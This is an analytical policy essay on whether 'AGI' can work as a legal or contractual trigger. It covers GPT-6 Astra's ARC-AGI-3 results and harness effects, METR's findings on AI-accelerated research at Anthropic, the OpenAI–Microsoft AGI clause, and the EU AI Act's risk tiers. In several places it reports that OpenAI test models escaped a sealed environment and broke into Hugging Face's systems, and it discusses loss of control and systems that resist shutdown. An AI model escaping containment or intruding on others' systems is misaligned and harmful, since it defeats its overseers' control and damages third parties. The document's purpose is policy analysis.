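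OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported. He said that declaring it would have no significance, though he also thought it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed that AGI was a marketing term but told the magazine that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

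On 6 September, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, according to Fortune (2026). Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) pointed out that Huang gave no definition. Months earlier he had offered a modest definition, which required only that an AI agent create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

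The claim that AGI had arrived had no legal effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) observed that the US government's pre-release review of models is voluntary, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI's safety decisions did affect the release of Astra and its planned successor, but they did not require the company to decide whether either model was AGI. Because OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack in its own safety rules, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, the company slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that OpenAI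 later dropped the planned release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. In one game, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The games assume only basic knowledge that people share, such as the idea of an object, so a model cannot do well just by relying on extensive training text.

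ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs its tests to measure how far current AI falls short of that standard. To measure efficiency, it had about 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its better setup, used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

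Efficiency can also be measured in money rather than actions. The highest-scoring run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,470 human attempts. Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" depends on which measure is used, and a statute that borrowed the foundation's definition would have to specify one.

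### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what tools a model can use and what information it keeps between requests. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model everything needed to solve the game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window.

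The difference is like that between a player who remembers their reasoning from one move to the next and one who must start each move from a page of notes. ARC Prize tried both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
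| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly raised Astra's score, although Astra did worse at "low" than with no reasoning. Effort made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

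OpenAI had argued for the second setup before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, the model failed after the first level without them and solved all six levels with them. The argument is reasonable, because people also keep their train of thought while playing the games. ARC Prize replies that the two setups measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

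Much of the early press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own earlier report on this point. The article also mentions that Nvidia built a harness that took another company's model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

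If a statute had classified any model that scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as AGI, Astra would have qualified in one harness but not in the other. Claude Opus 5 might have qualified because of software written by a firm that had not trained it. A statute could require inspectors to use the best harness available, but then a model's legal status would change whenever somebody wrote a better one.

Developers' own figures can change too. The Next Web reported that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed results. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% during the afternoon and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and setup, and Vincent Sunn Chen, an outside specialist at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are routine before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike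 Hardy, were more critical and used the word "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Even if the variation is routine, a court would struggle to apply a legal threshold that fell within those few points.

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told OpenAI for the launch post that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". His claim covered only performance on ARC-AGI-3, a limit that headlines can easily omit.

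### Marcus's objections and the argument since

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was more impressed than his reputation might suggest. For years he had argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra built them. In one game, it had invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of moves. He wanted to know how robust this ability is. He suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, and run into many problems with open-ended tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts had got early access while sceptics had not. He labelled all of this very tentative.

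Marcus was harsher about Huang, accusing him of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. He estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had written for a bet at the end of 2024, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

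The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the ten tasks. Some are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Another is learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, which is presumably where Astra comes closest. But the list also includes writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and hardly anyone could do even one of these.

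Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts from AGI towards superintelligence. It has a point, because Marcus helped develop *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Astra would probably still fall short of that standard, because the paper's scoring gives ten points to long-term memory storage, and Forrester concedes that what the model learns in a session "dies with the run".

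Forrester concludes that AGI has arrived in a "barely competent" form. Unlike Huang and Brockman, it had published criteria, in August 2025. It judges that Astra builds its own tools and learns within a session but is still weak at collaboration. However, a system at the stage Forrester says Astra has reached acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A good trainee can do that, so calling it *general* intelligence stretches the term.

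Walsh was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support a judgement either way. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

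Part of the dispute is about facts. More months of use will show whether Astra's world models work outside games, and early independent tests had mixed results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra hallucinated much less than its predecessor on a knowledge test but did worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Most of the dispute, however, is about what counts as AGI. Forrester and Marcus could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to call Astra AGI, because Forrester's standard is a supervised assistant and Marcus's is a Nobel laureate.

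### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that whether a system is AGI matters much less than people think. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Anyone who saw the first nuclear test knew that the bomb worked. An AI system's economic effects, unlike the bomb's power, depend on businesses finding uses for it. Firms must redesign jobs, build products around the technology and learn where it fails, which takes years or decades however well the model scores at release. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that no capability threshold brings sudden effects.

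They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system may still have little influence on the world, because people decide what it may control. Since a system's effects depend so much on those decisions, they conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. Brockman came close to conceding this when he guessed that, looking back in a couple of years, Astra might seem to be the point at which AGI was created.

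Altman, too, prefers to speak of a "continuous ramp", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would drop AGI even as a research goal. None of these people would expect much to happen when a committee certified a model as AGI.

One weakness in the argument from adoption is that a model can have effects before anyone adopts it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the incident required only skill at hacking, not AGI, so it is a stronger argument for thresholds based on particular abilities than for a general one.

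The more serious reply is that slow adoption elsewhere would not stop Good's loop inside an AI company. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new technology, but an AI company can start using a new model the week it finishes training. If the model speeds up AI research, the loop can start there. People who expect the loop to run fast believe that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence within a few years or less.

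Whether the loop runs away depends on a race between two factors. Suppose that a laboratory takes 12 months to build its next generation of AI, that each generation makes research $s$ times as fast, and that each new step requires $h$ times as much work as the last. If $h$ is smaller than $s$, the steps keep getting shorter, and in this idealised picture all of them together take

$$\frac{12}{1 - h/s} \text{ months.}$$

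If research speed doubles with each step and the work does not get harder, the steps take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on, for a total of two years. If the work becomes 1.5 times as hard with each step, the total is four years. If it becomes twice as hard, every step takes 12 months and there is no explosion. Real laboratories would hit limits on chips and electricity long before an infinite series ended, but small differences in how much harder the work gets with each step ($h$) still lead to very different outcomes.

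### The evidence on the loop

Until late 2026, most of the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads". The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading a piece of work is not the same as making it faster. Anthropic also reported that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace.

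In May, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

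The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

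METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

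The estimate depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and the contributions simply add, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 2 times with it. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the change.

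Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, people who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with another model. The models are improving only about twice as fast, so if the figure of 12 is right, something other than staff effort must be holding back progress, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments. Otherwise, the figure is another example of the problem METR described in May.

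METR's result suggests that research at Anthropic has recently sped up more than it has become harder. One year of data cannot show that this will continue. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, which points towards the fast view, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

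Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. He also stressed METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

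The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. In the same period, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast of an intelligence explosion back to 2027, according to Shapira's programme notes for *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. These forecasts assume that the trend will hold when AI has to do the parts of research that people still do, a stage for which nobody has data. They still deserve to be taken seriously. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not looking for a dramatic result when it took the measurements.

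### What the speed means for law

If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence is gradual, legislators can wait for harms, learn from them and write rules against them, as they usually do. The Hugging Face break-in would be an early example. The argument about whether Astra is AGI could then continue for years without much harm, since no urgent decision would depend on the answer.

The same argument would be dangerous if the step from AGI to superintelligence were fast. By the time experts agreed that a model was AGI, the company could have used it to build something much more capable. A law triggered by AGI would then take effect too late to help.

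Anthropic's voluntary rules, which include an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, give some idea of the delay. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. In the meantime, going by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models. The delay was this long even though the company cooperated, the threshold was specific and the evaluators worked on site. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed a further line in its rules, "dramatic acceleration", while McCandlish promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

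Both camps therefore have reason to dislike AGI as a legal trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor think nothing special happens at that point, so a duty that begins there is arbitrary, while those who expect a fast loop think it begins too late. Legislators who take the second view would want an earlier trigger, such as the ability to do AI research or a measured rise in a company's pace, and would want it to cover models that a company uses only internally. METR found the acceleration partly in unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed.

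Because of its AI research, such a trigger would cover the example system from the start of its three months of internal use. It would also cover many systems that never start an explosion of any kind, so it is better suited to imposing a duty to report or admit evaluators than to imposing a ban. A regulator would also need a legal right to the data, because METR saw Anthropic's figures by invitation and published only what the company allowed.

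## The AGI clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft

Brockman's remarks about AGI in September 2026 had no legal effect. Six months earlier, AGI was still a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. If OpenAI had formally declared then that it had achieved AGI, and a panel of experts had agreed, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

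### What the early agreements gave Microsoft

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of money for computing and would raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

In the same announcement, OpenAI described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it instead defines AGI, much as OpenAI's charter does, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A system that did most ordinary jobs better than people might meet this definition without being a world expert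 in anything.

By November 2023, OpenAI had stated on its website that the board of the non-profit that controlled it would determine when the company had attained AGI, according to text quoted by VentureBeat. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft had accepted its request to leave AGI "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity".

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes the effect as voiding Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The website's wording was narrower. It excluded the AGI system but apparently left the licences for earlier technology in place.

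Three of the board's six members (Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) also helped run the company. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board this decision was unusual but he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw a possible "big dispute", because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the non-profit's mission.

### The reported profit test

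In December 2024, the news site The Information reported another definition, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. "Only when" could mean that this profit test replaced the charter's definition or that OpenAI had to satisfy both.

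Evidence from the Musk trial makes the figure of about $100 billion more plausible but does not confirm the definition. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its early investments. A threshold of about $100 billion would have let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full, which in practice makes it a repayment term. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

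A money measure is appealing because an auditor can check profits without deciding what intelligence is. But profits also depend on prices, costs and competition. If two firms owned identical systems, and one sold access while the other gave it away, only the seller could pass a test based on profits earned. A company could also delay passing the test by spending its income on more chips.

The reported wording reduces the advantage of a financial test, because it requires only the *ability* to generate the profits. That ability has to be forecast, whereas past profits can be checked in a company's accounts. The two companies could have disagreed about the forecast almost as easily as about the meaning of AGI.

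### The expert panel of October 2025

Before the next revision, OpenAI's executives believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, since OpenAI alone could make the decision.

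The companies compromised in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders). In a joint statement published by Microsoft (2025), they agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify it.

The revised terms also changed which of Microsoft's rights would end with AGI. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover AGI models, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its exclusive rights would last only until AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

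"Research" meant the confidential methods for developing models, and it included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. For other models, it excluded the architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). After verification, Microsoft would have kept the released models but lost access to new methods for making better ones. If AI speeds up AI research, those methods and the internal models could be more valuable than the released models.

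In 2023, OpenAI presented the clause as a way to keep AGI out of Microsoft's commercial licence. It no longer served that purpose after the October 2025 revision, which let Microsoft use AGI models for years after AGI was declared. The terms that still depended on AGI mostly concerned payments, exclusivity and access to research.

### What changed in 2026

On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not disclose the definition, so the public could not tell whether the panel would apply the charter's wording, the reported profit test or both.

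Two months later, on 27 April, they announced new terms. According to the joint statement published by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive.

| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
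| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including AGI models | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Access to research | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

In July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership again and that Microsoft had given up exclusive access. The April terms had already ended exclusivity, so this may be a late report of the same change.

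The April statement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, agreed that the "until AGI" condition on the revenue share was gone. Brockman supported that reading when Astra launched. According to a report quoted by Siegler, he was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The clause therefore almost certainly has no effect now. The only real doubt is about access to research, which the April statement does not cover.

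Astra led to no formal declaration of AGI. The newsletter post *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials also left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is the OpenAI test closest to the contract's definition of AGI, although its tasks are much shorter than real jobs.

The same post points out that Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came 129 days after the April deal. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI gave that up in April and must now pay through 2030 or until it reaches the cap, whatever it builds. This change seems a simpler explanation for Brockman's freedom to talk about AGI than the suspicious one the timing suggests, because the word no longer affected what either company owed the other.

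### Why neither company could decide alone

The example system's owner has $2 billion in yearly revenue. Suppose it had the October 2025 terms and paid an investor 20% of its revenue, the rate *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives for OpenAI. Verified AGI would end these payments and save the firm $400 million a year, so the firm would have a strong reason to declare AGI early. The investor would have an equally strong reason to deny it for as long as possible. If the investor also owned 27% of the firm, as Microsoft did of OpenAI in October 2025, it would recover about $108 million of the lost payments through its shares but still lose about $292 million a year.

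An outside panel is a sensible answer to this conflict. OpenAI could start the process but not complete it, and Microsoft could not block it just by disagreeing. The panel could settle questions of fact, such as whether OpenAI's tests were sound and whether others could reproduce the results. It could also end the dispute, which is valuable because the two companies need to know what they owe each other.

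Siegler doubted that a panel could define AGI when nobody else can, including the two companies. But the panel only had to apply the contract's words to one system, which did not require a definition that every researcher would accept. Forrester's analysts and Marcus could have served on it together and reached a majority decision without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Siegler's objection still applies wherever the contract leaves the panel a choice. If the contract did not specify which humans to compare a system with, the panel would have to decide, and its decision could determine the result. Appointing the panel's members would then matter as much as testing the model. The October statement does not specify who would appoint them, how many would have to agree or whether either company could challenge their decision.

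### What a panel would need to know about the example system

Under the contract's 2019 definition, a panel would first have to decide what counts as economically valuable work. The example system matches the median professional on 80% of the desk tasks its owner tested. Even if this counts as outperforming humans and the tests represent all desk work, the system would do so at only 40% of all work by value if desk work made up half of that value. The definition requires "most", so desk work would have to make up more than 62.5% of the value for the system to qualify. The panel would need economic data as well as test results, and would have to choose whether to measure value by wages, hours or something else.

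It would also need to know which humans the definition refers to, because the system only matches the median professional but probably outperforms a randomly chosen adult at most professional tasks.

It is also unclear whether the system is "highly autonomous", because it does AI research under human direction and forgets everything between tasks. A panel would want records of real work showing how often people had to correct the system, remind it of earlier decisions or choose what it did next. The panel would also need the right to run its own tests, because the owner chose the tasks behind the 80% figure.

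The reported profit test would require different evidence. With revenue of $2 billion a year, no costs and no growth, the firm would take 50 years to make $100 billion in profit. If revenue doubled every year, still with no costs, total profit would pass $100 billion in the sixth year. The panel would be assessing the firm's business plan, since the AI system is the same in both calculations.

Neither definition singles out the system's ability to break into computers, and the research scales don't either. Leaving it out is reasonable in a contract about revenue and licences, but would not be in a safety law.

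### What carries over to public law

The separation between declaring AGI and verifying it would be useful in a statute, because a developer should not be the only judge of its own system. The fixed dates would also be useful. Microsoft's access to research was to end by 2030 even if nobody agreed that AGI had arrived, and a legislature could likewise make a duty begin on a set date, or earlier if a finding triggered it.

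Under the October 2025 agreement, the panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it. This worked because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI. Under a law that restricted AGI, however, a developer would gain from staying silent, so a regulator would need the power to open an inquiry itself and demand the evidence.

A regulator would also have to justify its decision in ways that a contractual panel would not. Two companies can agree to accept a panel's answer without reasons, and courts generally enforce an expert decision that the parties agreed would be final, barring something like fraud. A developer that never agreed to a regulator's judgement can reasonably expect an explanation and an appeal. In the United States, after *Loper Bright*, a court hearing that appeal would decide for itself what an unclear statutory term such as "AGI" meant, so the regulator's experts would have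 more influence over the facts than over the definition.

A public definition that must treat all developers equally could hardly use the reported profit test, because the $100 billion figure came from what one company's investors were due. Applied to every developer, the test could exempt a non-profit laboratory, or a firm that gave its models away, even if their systems were more capable than OpenAI's.

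The consequences of a mistake also differ. If the panel had wrongly verified AGI, the losses would have been mainly commercial, and money could have repaired much of the damage. Compensation might not repair the harm if a regulator wrongly cleared a system that its makers could not control. A safety regulator could therefore reasonably order more tests on weaker evidence than a contractual panel would require to verify AGI.

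A contract also gives weak protection to people who have not signed it, because the parties can generally change it whenever they both agree. A developer regulated by statute would have to persuade a legislature to change the law. OpenAI once presented the AGI exclusion as a benefit to humanity, but the current version of its *Our structure* mentions neither the exclusion nor a decision by the board that AGI has arrived.

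## The EU AI Act's risk tiers applied to a system without a fixed purpose

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its risk tiers depend mostly on what a system is for, not on whether it is AGI, and the example system has no single purpose.

### The four tiers and when they apply

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) sums up the Act's approach as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". Article 5 bans some practices outright. Article 6 makes other uses high-risk, and a firm may sell a system for them only if the system meets a long list of requirements. Article 50 requires certain systems to disclose that they are machines or that a machine made their output. Everything else belongs to the lowest tier, which contains the vast majority of AI applications, according to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under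 the EU AI Act*. Most of the examples in the table are Teichmann's.

| Tier | Examples | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk (Article 5) | Social scoring by governments; exploiting vulnerable people | A ban | 2 February 2025 (two newer bans: 2 December 2026) |
| High risk, by use (Article 6 and Annex III) | Sifting CVs, grading exams, scoring credit | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
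| High risk, by product (Article 6 and Annex I) | Safety components of medical devices | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited risk (Article 50) | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | Nothing specific to the tier | – |

Annex III matters most for a general system. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system. Annex I concerns products that already need an outside safety check under other EU laws.

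The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament and Council, 2026). It also postponed the duties for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Parliament and Council explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. More than 110 European businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026).

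The sixteen-month delay for Annex III is longer than the time between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This makes little difference to exam grading, where the harms are much the same whichever model is used, but it would be a serious problem if the tiers were the EU's main protection against more capable systems.

### How a system gets its purpose

The Act places most high-risk duties on the provider, roughly the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. The provider classifies its own system, and a supervisory authority can check the result.

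A provider first confirms that its product is an AI system, since the Act does not cover ordinary software. It then has to establish the system's intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends for it. The evidence is the provider's own instructions, advertisements, public statements and technical documents. If any of the purposes they describe appears in Annex III, the system is normally high-risk.

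The provider can still argue, under an exception in Article 6, that its particular system poses no significant risk, but it must write down its reasons before release and register the system. It cannot leave the high-risk tier just by adding a person to the process. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for or where people use it. A program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter approves every ranking.

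This procedure seems to fail when a provider has no particular purpose in mind. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address this case by treating high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose if the provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them. A firm that advertises a system for "any desk task" without such exclusions therefore also offers it for ranking job applicants, which makes the system high-risk.

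A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification. If the terms forbid using the system for recruitment but the firm's website shows a recruiter using it, the website counts against the firm. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the firm's material.

The Commission takes some account of ability. Its presumption applies in particular where a system's capabilities make a high-risk use feasible and foreseeable, so a more capable system needs more exclusions. However, a firm can keep a system that outperforms every professional out of the high-risk tier if it gets all the exclusions right, and a mediocre chatbot falls into that tier if its maker advertises it carelessly.

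The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Suppose the firm properly excludes recruitment from the system's intended uses, but an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway. Under the current rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a system, including a general-purpose one, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The employer therefore takes on the provider's duties, and the firm that built the system is no longer the provider of that specific system.

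The original firm must normally help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, points out that this duty can draw firms with no high-risk business of their own into other companies' compliance work.

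But the original firm has no duty to help the employer if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The same exclusion keeps the firm out of the high-risk tier. The employer must then document a system it did not train and cannot inspect. It might rely on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires suppliers and high-risk providers to agree in writing on the information needed, but a firm that forbade the use has little reason to sign such an agreement.

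This arrangement seems reasonable for hiring. The employer chose to ignore the instructions, and it knows its applicants and jobs better than the developer does. If it cannot get the information it needs, it should buy a system built and tested for recruitment. But this reasoning depends on the employer knowing that it has become a provider, and a manager who pastes forty CVs into a general assistant and asks for the best five probably does not know that.

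### Whether risk belongs to uses

Regulating AI systems by their purpose works well when lawmakers can name the dangerous uses in advance. The argument against relying on purpose for AGI is that a general system can take up tasks nobody has named. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can extend it within limits, which works when new uses appear one at a time.

Loss of control is even harder to fit into a list of uses, because it would not be anyone's use of the system. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing them, so their purpose, as far as they had one, was to take part in an evaluation. Adding more uses to Annex III would not have covered what they did.

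While negotiating the Act, the EU's lawmakers accepted part of this argument and added a category for general-purpose AI models, with duties that apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. They did not change the tiers, so a system that could automate AI research or prevent people from switching it off is still assigned to a tier by its declared purpose.

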